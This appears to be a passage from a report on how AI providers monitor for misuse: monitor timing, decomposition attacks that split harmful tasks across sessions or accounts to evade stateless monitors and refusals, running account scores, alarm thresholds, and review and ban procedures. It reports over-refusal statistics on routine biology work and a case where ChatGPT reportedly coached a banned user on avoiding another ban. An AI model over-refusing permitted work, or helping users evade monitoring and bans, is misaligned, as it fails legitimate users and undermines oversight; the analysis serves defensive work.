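AUC credits a monitor for a flag anywhere in the session. Pramod and colleagues also measured when the first flag came. For each harmful transcript they defined a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the customer's overall goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, an agent steals employees' passwords. The window opens at message 25, where the agent sets out to send a deceptive email, and closes at message 68, where it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag on message 1 would be too early to justify, and one on message 71 would come after the theft.

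The table shows four of the monitors, all using the same 26-billion-parameter model. In the last two columns, each monitor can flag up to 10% of harmless sessions, with the threshold chosen separately to give the best result in each column.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | AUC | Harmful sessions flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | That action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
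| The whole session so far | The intent behind the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole session so far | The agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that another model call has picked out | Those passages | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the best AUC had the worst timing of the four. Nearly all the badly timed flags were too early. The best-AUC monitor could flag the customer's messages as well as the agent's, and it usually flagged the request just before the agent's first harmful act, one message before the window opened. Other monitors flagged preparatory steps. Pramod and colleagues read 21 of the early flags and found only one raised before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

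So some of the bad timing comes from a strict definition. How much the timing matters depends on what the provider does with a flag. If a flag ends the session, flagging early may cut off a customer who hasn't yet done anything forbidden. Stolen data can't be recovered by ending the session late. If a flag only adds to the account's record, being a few messages early does little damage.

In some transcripts, the agent refuses at the point where it would otherwise have started to do harm. The benchmark counts a flag on these transcripts as a false alarm because no harm follows. Most of the models tested as action-rating monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. But many of these flags would be useful to a provider policing its accounts, because it wants to know when a customer asked for something forbidden, even if the model refused.

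The Iris probe's timing was better by its own measure, which counts a harmful request as harm. Its first flag came in the first harmful chunk in 56% of the 2,828 harmful sessions, earlier in 10% and later in 28%. The other 6% had no flag.

The edges of the harm window are uncertain. Language models marked where each window opens, and two models that labelled the same 40 transcripts marked exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. A single model also generated the agents' side of every transcript and simulated their tools, so real sessions may be messier.

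### Why split requests defeat a monitor without memory

The monitors described so far keep no information after a session ends, so a customer can evade them by spreading a harmful project over several sessions. Suppose the project needs five pieces of information or code, and hundreds of honest customers ask for each piece every week. If an abuser asks for each piece in a separate session, each request looks just like the honest ones. A monitor that reads one request at a time must either block them all, including those from hundreds of honest customers, or allow them all and let the abuser collect all five pieces. A more accurate classifier won't help, because the evidence is in the combination of requests.

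Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, tested whether a monitor can detect harmful requests that have been split into smaller questions. They took biology questions that leading models refuse and related ones that the models answer, and had another model break both kinds into smaller questions. They then asked Llama Guard which of the smaller questions came from the refused set. Its AUC was 0.60, not much better than chance, compared with 0.71 when the harmful questions were hidden in jailbreaks. Training it on examples of these attacks raised the AUC to 0.89 for jailbreaks but only 0.76 for split requests.

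Splitting a harmful task also gets past the model's own refusals. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the same harmful tasks in three ways. The attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task came in one prompt, 26% when the parts came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. Two of the models showed no meaningful rise. The experiment covered only two tasks, too few to rank the models, but it shows that a provider can't rely on refusals alone.

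### What to remember about an account

The obvious remedy is to keep a record of what each customer has asked for. Brown and colleagues kept a short list of each user's most suspicious prompts and gave it to a language model along with each new prompt. With a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the judge has to be capable enough to connect the prompts. The list takes few resources to maintain, but accounts with a lot of ordinary traffic were still difficult. As the proportion of harmless requests grew, the monitor raised more false alarms for each abuser it caught.

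Isak and Dressman keep a record of what the customer has obtained. Experts first write a list of the components that each type of attack needs. After each session, a language model reads the answers, ignores the customer's explanations, and ticks off any components that the answers supplied. Each session becomes a row of zeros and ones, and the account's record has a one wherever any session had a one:

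- Session A: 1 0 0 0 0
- Session B: 0 0 1 0 0
- Session C: 1 0 0 0 1
- Account: 1 0 1 0 1

This account has three of the five components. If the provider's threshold is 60%, the monitor flags the account, and the reviewer can see which components it has and which sessions they came from. Harmless sessions and repeated requests for the same component don't change the count.

In a test with 336 scenarios, the checklist caught 75.0% of the attacks. A monitor that judged each session alone caught 44.6%, and one that kept the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%. About 95% of each monitor's flags were correct, although the test contained far more abuse than real traffic does. The checklist beat the message list by only three points, but it was steadier when an account's history was very repetitive. Repeated messages can fill a fixed-length list and push out other evidence. The message list's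 recall fell from 59% to 43% in the most repetitive histories, while the checklist's stayed between 62% and 73%. The checklist's main weakness is that it can recognise only attacks whose components an expert has already listed.

### A running score, worked through

A provider can also add up the scores from its other monitors, but it has to decide how far back to count. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) argues for scoring sessions, because a single request is mostly noise and a total over the account's whole life hides when an attack began. Another compromise between these extremes is a total that gives older scores less weight.

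Take one invented account that sends a mildly suspicious request every day for ten days, along with ordinary work that scores zero. Each suspicious request is the sort of thing a security student might ask. The provider's monitor scores requests from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm at 0.8. The provider also keeps a running score for the account, with an alarm at 2.5:

today's running score = 0.9 × yesterday's running score + today's request score

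| Day | Request score | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.48 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.83 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 2.29 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.67 |

No single request scores near 0.8, but the running score passes 2.5 on the tenth day. If a real student sent one request scoring 0.5 on each of three consecutive days, their running score would peak at about 1.36 and fall to 0.65 a week later.

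Weak evidence can add up quickly. If a certain kind of request is twice as common among abusers as among honest customers, ten independent requests of that kind multiply the odds of abuse by 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024. But ten questions from a security student working on one honest project aren't independent, and a provider that treats them as independent will wrongly accuse many such students.

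The fading also makes slow abuse harder to detect. With these settings, a customer whose requests each score 0.4 and come a week apart never reaches a running score above about 0.8. A checklist that never fades would still record what that customer obtained.

Busy accounts cause the opposite problem. Suppose a company's app sends 10,000 requests a day, and ten innocent ones score 0.3 each. The running score reaches 3.0 on the first day, and the monitor flags the company. The provider could raise the threshold for large customers, but then an abuser using the app could send more abusive requests before the monitor flags the account. Scoring each end user separately is better, if the company supplies reliable identifiers.

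*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that account scores also fail when one person uses several accounts that the provider can't link. A provider can look for links in payment details and network addresses, or compare the work done on different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups similar transcripts from different accounts as they arrive and sends only the rare suspicious group to a language model. It caught more of the split-up cyber attacks than a comparable standard monitor, caught them earlier, and added almost no delay to most traffic. Attackers who worked very hard to disguise their tasks could still hide some of the evidence and complete part of the work.

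### Searching stored traffic

The slowest layer searches the traffic a provider has kept. It may run days or weeks after the traffic arrives, so it can't stop an answer, but it can spend longer on each account and look for things that nobody knew to look for at the time.

Such a search often starts from something the provider has just learned. After banning one account, staff can search for the same instructions, web domains or payment details elsewhere. A simple text search can trace clues like the identical text in Alibaba's copying requests across thousands of accounts. When engineers build a better classifier, they can run it over last month's traffic to find what the old one missed. Rereading all the traffic with a large language model would be expensive, so it makes sense to narrow it down first with a text search or a cheap classifier.

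There is little public evidence on how much these searches find, and the known examples are mostly successes. One is Anthropic's 30-day search for research linked to hostile states. Brown and colleagues mention another, in which audits after the fact led OpenAI to close dozens of accounts tied to people using its models to get remote jobs under false identities. OpenAI said it would also need information from other organisations to understand the whole scheme.

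A provider can search only the data it has stored. The biology platform that Anthropic banned used a service with zero data retention, so there would have been no old prompts to search, and a live classifier had to flag the activity.

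## Setting the alarm threshold when abuse is rare

A provider that lowers its monitor's alarm threshold catches more abusers but also flags more innocent customers. Because innocent customers far outnumber abusers, even a tiny error rate among them can produce more false flags than correct ones.

### One million accounts, 100 abusers

Suppose a provider has one million accounts, of which 100 are abusive. Its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 90 abusive accounts and about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. Precision is 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flagged account, the reviews take about 180 hours, only 15 of which are spent on abusive accounts.

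The same result follows from the odds of abuse:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

Before the flag, the odds that an account is abusive are 1 to 9,999. The flag multiplies them by 0.9/0.001, or 900. The flag is strong evidence, but the odds started so low that about eleven in twelve flagged customers are innocent.

A better detection rate hardly changes this. A lower false-positive rate changes it a lot:

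| Monitor | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 182 hours |
| Detects 100%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% | 183 hours |
| Detects 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 32 hours |
| Detects 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 1,682 hours |

The provider can also pass flags to a stronger monitor before anyone reads them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on security alerts. With Google's Gemini 4 as the last stage, the recommended pipeline went from 13.3 false alarms a day to 3.3 and kept every attack the earlier stages found. Several other pipelines reduced false alarms by discarding real attacks, which lowered their detection rate from 53% to between 30% and 41%. In the example above, removing three-quarters of the false flags would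 raise precision to 26% and cut the review time to 57 hours, provided the stronger monitor didn't also dismiss abusers.

### How errors add up over an account's life

The 0.1% in that example was a rate per account. A monitor that scores single requests can make a new mistake with every request. If it wrongly flags a share p of innocent requests, and its errors are independent, a customer who sends n innocent requests gets at least one flag with probability

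1 − (1 − p)^n

If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, a customer who sends 100 requests has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag. The chance rises to 63% for 1,000 requests and almost 100% for 10,000. To keep it at 1% for a customer who sends 1,000 requests, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one request in 100,000.

Real errors are not independent, because a customer whose work resembles misuse will keep setting off the monitor. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits for when nothing is known about how errors cluster. If each of a customer's n requests has a chance p of being wrongly flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is between p and n × p, capped at 100%. For the customer with 1,000 requests, the range is 0.1% to 100%. The chance is 0.1% if one customer in 1,000 is flagged on every request and the rest are never flagged.

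One published estimate suggests that affected requests are strongly clustered. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that a Claude Fable 5 safeguard, which limits help with building advanced AI models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If the affected requests were scattered at random, an organisation that sent 10,000 requests would have a 95% chance of having at least one affected. The estimate includes requests that Anthropic meant to affect, so it isn't a false-positive rate. But the clustering shows why a provider has to count false flags per account instead of calculating them from the rate per request.

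### A weak monitor can catch a persistent abuser

This accumulation can also work in the provider's favour. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (Greenblatt, 2024) considers a lab whose model could help a small group of non-experts build a biological weapon. Such a group would probably need at least hundreds of answers, but the paper's calculation uses only 100. It also assumes that the provider can afford to have people check the most suspicious 0.1% of requests, and that a skilled abuser's harmful request has only a 5% chance of being among them.

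The provider has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of catching at least one of the abuser's 100 requests. About half of such abusers would trigger a flag within their first 14 requests. One confirmed case is enough for the provider to ban the person and call the police.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time:

| Assumption | Chance of catching the abuser in time |
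|---|---|
| 100 requests needed, 5% caught, independent misses, immediate review | 99.4% |
| Review takes as long as 50 further requests | 92.3% |
| Review takes as long as 80 further requests | 64.2% |
| Only 30 requests needed | 78.5% |
| Only 10 requests needed | 40.1% |
| Harmful requests look like honest ones, so the monitor flags only 0.1% of them | 9.5% |
| One trick gets every request past the monitor | 0% |

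The least safe assumption is that misses are independent, because an abuser who finds a trick that works will use it again. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes "universal jailbreaks", which consistently get past a model's safeguards on most of the harmful questions in a field. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the newest version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding one. Expert testers did find some against an earlier version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

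Greenblatt proposes using several different monitors, so that one trick is unlikely to fool them all, and banning people before they can practise much. Some evidence supports using different monitors. Cunningham and colleagues found that an activation probe and a separate text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did, and that combining them stopped more attacks.

Using several monitors doesn't help if they all check each request in isolation and the abuser splits the project into innocent-looking questions. The abuser then has the same chance of being flagged, 9.5%, as an honest biologist who sends 100 requests.

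The calculation also assumes one account per person. An abuser with many accounts can continue after each ban, and at a 5% risk per request would lose about five accounts while getting 100 requests through. Greenblatt's proposal therefore requires a passport or similar identification for access to the biology model. This check is important because Anthropic has found pools of accounts, some with thousands of accounts each.

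Even if every assumption holds, a 0.6% chance of success per attempt is too high when many people try. With 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. To address this, Greenblatt suggests that if more than three police investigations are open at once, the provider must shut down the service or make the monitoring much more reliable.

Speed matters because an automated script can send 100 requests in minutes. Greenblatt suggests pausing users who have many requests waiting for review. This limits the damage but also makes innocent customers wait.

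### If a few answers are enough

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) support the assumption that an abuser needs many requests. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, they expect harmful biology projects, like useful ones, to need repeated exchanges with the model, with results from a physical laboratory in between. Greenblatt acknowledges that a model might instead help by giving one to 30 exceptionally good answers, but doubts this would help much with bioterrorism.

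A commenter on the proposal objected that this could change as models improve. A model better than human experts might make real progress on a weapon from a single broad question. It would also attract governments, which have little reason to attack a model no better than the experts they can hire. Greenblatt agreed, but replied that by then AI might already have transformed the world so completely that humans would not have to deal with the problem. The main exception would be a specialised tool that designs drugs, viruses or proteins with little human help. Greenblatt hoped a person could check every request to such a tool, but still found the prospect "pretty scary overall".

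The reply looks weaker now than it did in 2024. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that Fable 5, a publicly sold general-purpose model, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help. A provider can no longer assume that an abuser gets only what a human expert could have supplied, although this doesn't show that a few answers would be enough to build a weapon. For the most dangerous subjects, the provider has a good reason to block requests immediately instead of waiting for flags to accumulate.

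### Innocent customers whose work looks dangerous

False flags fall mostly on people who work in the same fields as the abusers. In 2026 the biology software company LatchBio tested six openly available classifiers on 40 routine research tasks and 33 tasks with a hidden danger, such as a disguised pathogen genome (*Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*). Llama Guard 4 caught the largest share of the dangerous tasks, 76%, but it also flagged 55% of the routine ones, so its flag multiplies the odds that a task is dangerous by only about 1.4. Nemotron flagged 12% of the routine tasks but only 9% of the dangerous ones.

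Disease names seem to have caused many of the false flags. Five of the six classifiers flagged a plan to control malaria by altering mosquito genes, and four flagged an Ebola diagnostic test. Llama Guard 4 assigned its weapons category to legitimate research 34 times and to the dangerous tasks three times. It usually flagged the dangerous tasks it caught under a different category, such as misuse of a code interpreter.

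Mistral's Shieldstral outputs a continuous score, but no threshold could have fixed it. The routine tasks scored higher on average (0.072) than the dangerous ones (0.005), so lowering the threshold flagged innocent researchers first.

The test was small. Many of the dangers could be found only by analysing a data file, so a customer who openly asked for a weapon would be easier to catch. LatchBio picked tasks that might confuse a classifier, so the 55% shows what a vaccine researcher could experience but isn't an estimate for ordinary traffic.

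The large providers' own systems have a similar problem. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and agent software from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. These refused between 7% and 74% of routine biology tasks, and between 1% and 62% of tasks with a concealed hazard. Combinations that refused more of the routine tasks also refused more of the hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), which suggests that they were mostly reacting to the wording. GPT-5.5 itself refused only 4% of routine tasks, but OpenAI's filter blocked another 40%.

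A high refusal rate isn't evidence of good detection. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models matched sets of protein-design prompts that differed mainly in how dangerous the target was. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at separating the dangerous prompts from the benign ones, but it ranked only seventh by refusal rate.

False-positive rates measured on ordinary work are much lower. The next table compares them with rates on harmless work that resembles misuse.

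| Monitor | Ordinary work | Harmless work that resembles misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's newest classifiers, from Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% of real requests, including any correct flags | Not reported |
| Iris probe at its 5% threshold, from Alfano and colleagues | 0.56% of coding sessions | 5.73% of security requests |
| Google's selected probe, from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* | 0.7% of short coding prompts | 6.7% of short security prompts; 11.5% of longer security conversations |
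| Llama Guard 4, from LatchBio | Not tested | 55% of biology tasks |

For both probes, people asking legitimate security questions were about ten times as likely to get a false flag as people doing ordinary coding, a difference that a single average would hide. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic in which the classifiers ran without affecting customers. The classifiers were designed to detect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons work, so most of that traffic was unrelated to what they were checking for.

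### Deliberate false positives

Providers choose to accept some false positives. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to Opus, a less capable model. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users but considered the possible harm catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to Opus by about 85% in its tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus.

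Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of hacking-related requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A new classifier then stopped one reported bypass of the safeguards in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

The margin affected people who had no interest in weapons or hacking. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% in independent testing affected by the safeguards.

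The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a false positive. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It intends to block the high-risk group, which includes testing a company's defences with its permission. Blocking a professional who does this work counts as correct under the policy, even though the professional is innocent. Someone comparing two providers' false-positive rates should first check whether both count such cases the same way.

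### Choosing by review capacity

The simplest way to set a threshold is to work backwards from how many flags the reviewers can handle. Three people who each review flags for six hours a day, at ten minutes a flag, can handle 108 a day, so the provider sets the threshold at which the monitor produces about that many.

This keeps the queue under control, but the threshold then depends on staffing rather than danger. If abuse doubles, the provider has to raise the threshold to keep the queue the same length, when it should be investigating more. Flagging a fixed percentage of traffic can create too much work even when the percentage is small. At a million requests a day, flagging 0.1% means 1,000 flags and about 167 hours of review every day.

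### Choosing by a target error rate

A provider can instead decide what share of innocent accounts it is willing to flag, then choose the threshold that catches the most abuse within that limit. It needs a lot of innocent accounts to check that the threshold meets the limit. Gao gives the minimum number for 95% confidence:

number of innocent accounts = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − target false-positive rate)

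The minimum is 59 accounts for a 5% target and 2,995 for a 0.1% target. A provider that uses only the minimum has to set the threshold at the highest score any of these accounts received. The accounts must also be independent, so 3,000 requests from one customer are not enough. Measuring the rate itself takes more data. A rule of thumb from Cisco, the networking company, implies about 16,000 innocent samples to measure a 0.1% rate to within half its value.

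Even a carefully set threshold can fail on new traffic. In one of Gao's tests with AI agents, thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 19% to 20%. One monitor in the same test had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 harmful cases. A good AUC doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch anything at the strict thresholds a large provider needs.

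The target can also be a detection rate. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) sets the threshold from recorded attacks. To stop 90% of attacks using 99 recorded ones, the provider chooses the least strict threshold that would have stopped at least 90 of them in time. A new attack drawn from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of being stopped in time, however the scores are distributed. But the guarantee doesn't cover abusers who behave differently from the recorded ones, and it doesn't limit false alarms, so a monitor that ended every conversation would satisfy it.

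### Choosing by expected harm

A third approach is to compare the cost of the two mistakes. Let P be the probability that a flagged account is abusive, H the harm that acting would prevent, and C the cost of acting against an innocent customer. Acting is worthwhile on average when P × H is greater than (1 − P) × C, which means when

P > C / (C + H)

Suppose that stopping an abuser prevents $50,000 of harm and that each response would prevent all of it. With invented costs, the thresholds would be:

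| Response | Cost if the customer is innocent | Act when the probability of abuse is above |
|---|---|---|
| Have someone review the account | $10 | 0.02% |
| Pause the account for a day | $200 | 0.4% |
| Ban the account | $5,000 | 9% |

In the opening example, a flagged account has an 8% probability of being abusive, which is enough for a review or a pause but not quite enough for a ban. P has to be the actual probability of abuse, and a monitor's score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance. The provider can estimate P by reviewing a sample of accounts in each score range and calculating the fraction that are abusive.

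The formula sets a very low threshold for a ban when the possible harm is enormous. If H is $1 billion, the threshold is a probability of one in 200,000, so the provider would ban huge numbers of innocent people. A milder response, such as switching the customer to a weaker model for one answer, makes more sense. The provider may also underestimate C, because most of it falls on the customer, such as a student who loses a week's work.

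Google used a version of this approach for its Gemini probes. When choosing the threshold, it gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. These weights apply to error rates, not numbers of people, so if one request in 10,000 were an attack, a missed attack would count about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm on an ordinary request. The low weight on security questions helps explain why the probe flagged them so often.

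### Several thresholds at once

A provider can use more than one threshold. Anthropic's newest classifiers use a probe that takes little compute to send about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger check, and the whole system refuses only 0.05%. The first threshold can be much lower than the second because a false alarm there only uses a little extra compute. Greenblatt suggests that people might review the most suspicious 0.2% of requests, while the provider automatically rejects the most suspicious 2% or sends them to a weaker model.

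Thresholds for acting against an account also have to allow for flags accumulating as a customer sends more requests. The next table uses Greenblatt's rates of 5% for harmful requests and 0.1% for innocent ones. It assumes that errors are independent and that each customer sends 100 requests.

| Flags needed before action | Innocent customer reaches this number | Abuser reaches this number |
|---|---|---|
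| 1 | 9.5% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 88.2% |

Waiting for a second flag cuts false alarms by about 95% and lowers the detection rate by only three percentage points. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because a vaccine researcher who gets one false flag is likely to get another. The number of flags required also has to rise with the account's traffic, since an innocent customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 26% chance of reaching two flags.

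Greenblatt accepts that automatic rejections show an abuser which attempts failed, and suggests watching for users who keep rewording a rejected request.

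## Reviewing flags and acting on accounts

After a monitor flags an account, the provider has to decide whether the flag is right and how to respond. A mistake in either decision can put an innocent company out of business or let a dangerous person continue the abuse.

### One flag, from triage to appeal

Suppose a monitor flags an account 14 times in one night for requests about hiding a program from antivirus software. The account belongs to a small company, which may be testing its clients' defences with their permission or writing malware.

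An automatic triage program first groups the 14 flags into one case, looks up the account's history and decides how soon a person should review the case. It should not count the flags as 14 separate pieces of evidence, because they all come from one evening's work on one project. It also should not sort the queue by the monitor's score alone, because a confident flag for spam would then go ahead of an uncertain one for a planned killing.

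A reviewer then opens the case. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that its reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can find a violation, send the case for closer investigation or dismiss it. In the antivirus case, a reviewer would also need to know:

- whether the model answered or refused;
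- who wrote the suspicious text, which could be an employee, an end user, a thief with a stolen key, or a stranger whose web page an AI agent had read;
- what the company does, and whether the rest of its traffic fits;
- how any earlier flags on the account ended;
- whether the account shares a payment card or network address with banned ones.

Reviewers may not have a customer's earlier prompts to read. Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, lets customers turn on zero data retention in their settings. For those customers, its reviewers would have to rely on logs and other metadata.

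Reviewers make mistakes too. They may not know enough virology to recognise a routine experiment, or may misread a joke in a foreign language. They can also get used to dismissing flags. In the earlier example, only 90 of the 1,090 flagged accounts were abusive, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right about 92% of the time.

Even careful reviewers would wrongly judge many innocent customers to be abusers. If they correctly judged 90% of the abusers and 95% of the innocent customers in that example, they would identify 131 customers as abusers, of whom 50 (38%) would be innocent. Requiring a second reviewer to agree would reduce the number of innocent customers to two or three and still catch 73 abusers, if the second reviewer were equally accurate and made errors independently. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people who read the same misleading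 conversation often make the same mistake.

A provider that acts against an account has to give the customer some explanation. An honest security company can't respond usefully to a notice that the account "broke our rules", but if the provider names the rule and the date of the requests, the company can send its client's written permission. A malware author could use the same details to work out what to disguise, so the provider might leave out how it found the requests.

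The customer can then appeal. OpenAI accepts appeals and reviews them to confirm the outcome. An appeal is most useful if a new reviewer handles it and the customer can add evidence, since the first reviewer would probably reach the same decision from the same text. Providers should count the decisions they reverse, but the total will understate their mistakes because some innocent customers will move to a competitor instead of appealing.

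### Responses from a blocked answer to a police report

The provider has many options between ignoring a flag and banning the customer.

| Response | Case for it when the evidence is weak | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block one answer | An innocent customer loses little | An abuser learns which wording failed |
| Route to a weaker model | The customer still gets an answer | The weaker model may still help an abuser |
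| Warn the customer | A careless customer can fix the problem, and an honest one can explain | An abuser learns that someone is watching |
| Limit the rate of requests | A script can do less while the case waits for review | It hardly matters if a few answers are enough |
| Ask for proof of identity | An innocent customer can often clear things up quickly | Some honest people lack the documents, and criminals can use other people's |
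| Suspend the account | It stops possible harm, and the provider can undo it | A business that depends on the model may stop working |
| Ban the account | Little, unless the possible harm is very serious | An innocent customer loses the service, while an abuser may open another account |
| Report to the police | They can check facts that the provider can't, such as whether someone has a gun | A mistake can lead to a search or an arrest |

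When the evidence is weak, the best response is often to gather more. Google may first email a customer to understand the use and find a way to bring it within the rules. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) suggests extra logging and review when a classifier is unsure. Monitoring an account without telling the customer also avoids alerting an abuser, but it lets any harm continue.

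A provider need not apply these responses in a fixed order. It might report a threat to a child after one conversation, yet send several warnings before banning someone for spam. If someone steals a customer's API key, banning the account would punish the victim, so the provider should cancel the key and tell the customer.

OpenAI is adding steps short of a ban to ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. OpenAI already bans accounts that it finds have broken its rules on violence. The October 2026 announcement gave no figures for chats ended or for accounts paused or banned.

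### The providers' published procedures

Providers publish rather different amounts about what happens after a flag.

| Provider | Who looks at a flag | Published responses | Notice and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, for its Gemini API | Staff, who confirm or correct the automatic verdict under written guidelines | Email, temporary limits, temporary suspension, permanent closure | It may email the customer first; the policy describes no appeal |
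| OpenAI, for violence on ChatGPT | Trained reviewers, with a deeper investigation for the most serious cases | Ban, including the person's other accounts; report to the police | It tells users that they have crossed a line, and it accepts appeals |
| Anthropic, for threat investigations | Investigators, who also try to identify the person | Ban; sharing findings with governments and other partners | Its description covers neither |
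| Together AI | Its terms allow monitoring but describe no review | Suspension or termination | "Reasonable steps" to give written notice beforehand; the suspension clause has no appeal |

The documents cover different kinds of cases, so the table can't show which provider is strictest. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigations of malicious users, whom it would make little sense to warn. OpenAI warns businesses that use its API, and usually gives them seven days to stop the flagged requests before it cuts off access to a model.

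Google reserves permanent closure for serious violations, but closure can also cover other Google services. This makes a ban harder for abusive customers to ignore, but it also makes a mistaken ban more harmful to legitimate ones.

Together AI can suspend a customer to prevent "a credible risk of harm", even if it hasn't established that the customer broke the rules. Warning customers before a suspension gives an honest business time to object or make other arrangements, but it also lets an abuser finish. A provider can reduce that problem by blocking the dangerous type of request as soon as it sends the notice.

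DeepInfra, another host of open-weight models, generally logs only metadata, so a reviewer could start with little more than a request's ID and cost. A ban would be hard to justify on that basis, so the reviewer would need to inspect new traffic or ask the customer for an explanation.

Under the terms described earlier, Microsoft and Amazon review flagged traffic on Foundry and Bedrock themselves and do not pass the stored text to the lab that made the model. If a person has one account with AWS and another with Anthropic, a reviewer at either company may see only part of that person's activity. The two companies could still compare payment details or network addresses if their contracts and privacy law allowed it.

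### When the abuser is the customer's own user

Suppose a homework app has 20,000 users and one of them asks it for help with a bomb. The provider sees the request under the app company's account, so banning that account would also punish the company and the other 19,999 users.

If the company sends an identifier for each end user, the provider can block that one user and tell the company why. Without identifiers, the provider can send the company the time and ID of the bad request, and the company can look for the user in its own logs. In the meantime, the provider can refuse similar requests from the whole app, which is less precise than blocking one user but much less disruptive than cutting off everyone.

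The provider then needs to check that the abuse has stopped. Even if the company blocks the user, that person could return under a new email address. The company might also be dishonest, and could invent an end user, blame that user for its own requests and claim to have fixed the problem. If the same project continues under one new identifier after another, the provider has good reason to treat the company as the abuser.

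There are a few situations in which cutting off the whole account makes sense:

- The company ignores notices, or can't control its users.
- Most of the traffic is abusive.
- The account exists to resell access against the rules, so its identifiers mean little.
- The possible harm is too serious to wait, and the provider can't block it any other way.

The contract usually gives the provider the power to act on a customer's account. Together AI, for example, makes the customer responsible for prompts, outputs and its user accounts, and forbids customers from reselling the service. But being responsible under the contract doesn't mean the customer took part in the abuse. If a provider would ban a private individual after one request for bomb-making instructions, it should usually give a large app that passes on the same request a chance to find the user who sent it.

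### A ban is worth what a new account costs

A ban stops someone only if opening another account is difficult. In the earlier example, an abuser with a 5% risk of detection per request lost about five accounts while getting 100 requests through. If each replacement costs $2 for an email address and a virtual payment card, the five bans add $10 to the project's cost, but they add $2,000 if each replacement needs a new verified identity that costs $400. These prices are invented, but the difference helps explain why the copying operations described earlier could switch accounts so quickly after a ban.

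Providers can also make bans harder to evade by finding replacement accounts sooner. OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts along with the flagged one, and try to stop the user from opening new ones. This works less well when the user changes every detail that might link the accounts.

OpenAI's system for detecting repeat offenders missed one such account in a case that ended in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the shooter had then used a second account. OpenAI discovered that account only after the shooter's name became public. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that ChatGPT reportedly gave the shooter tips on avoiding another ban.

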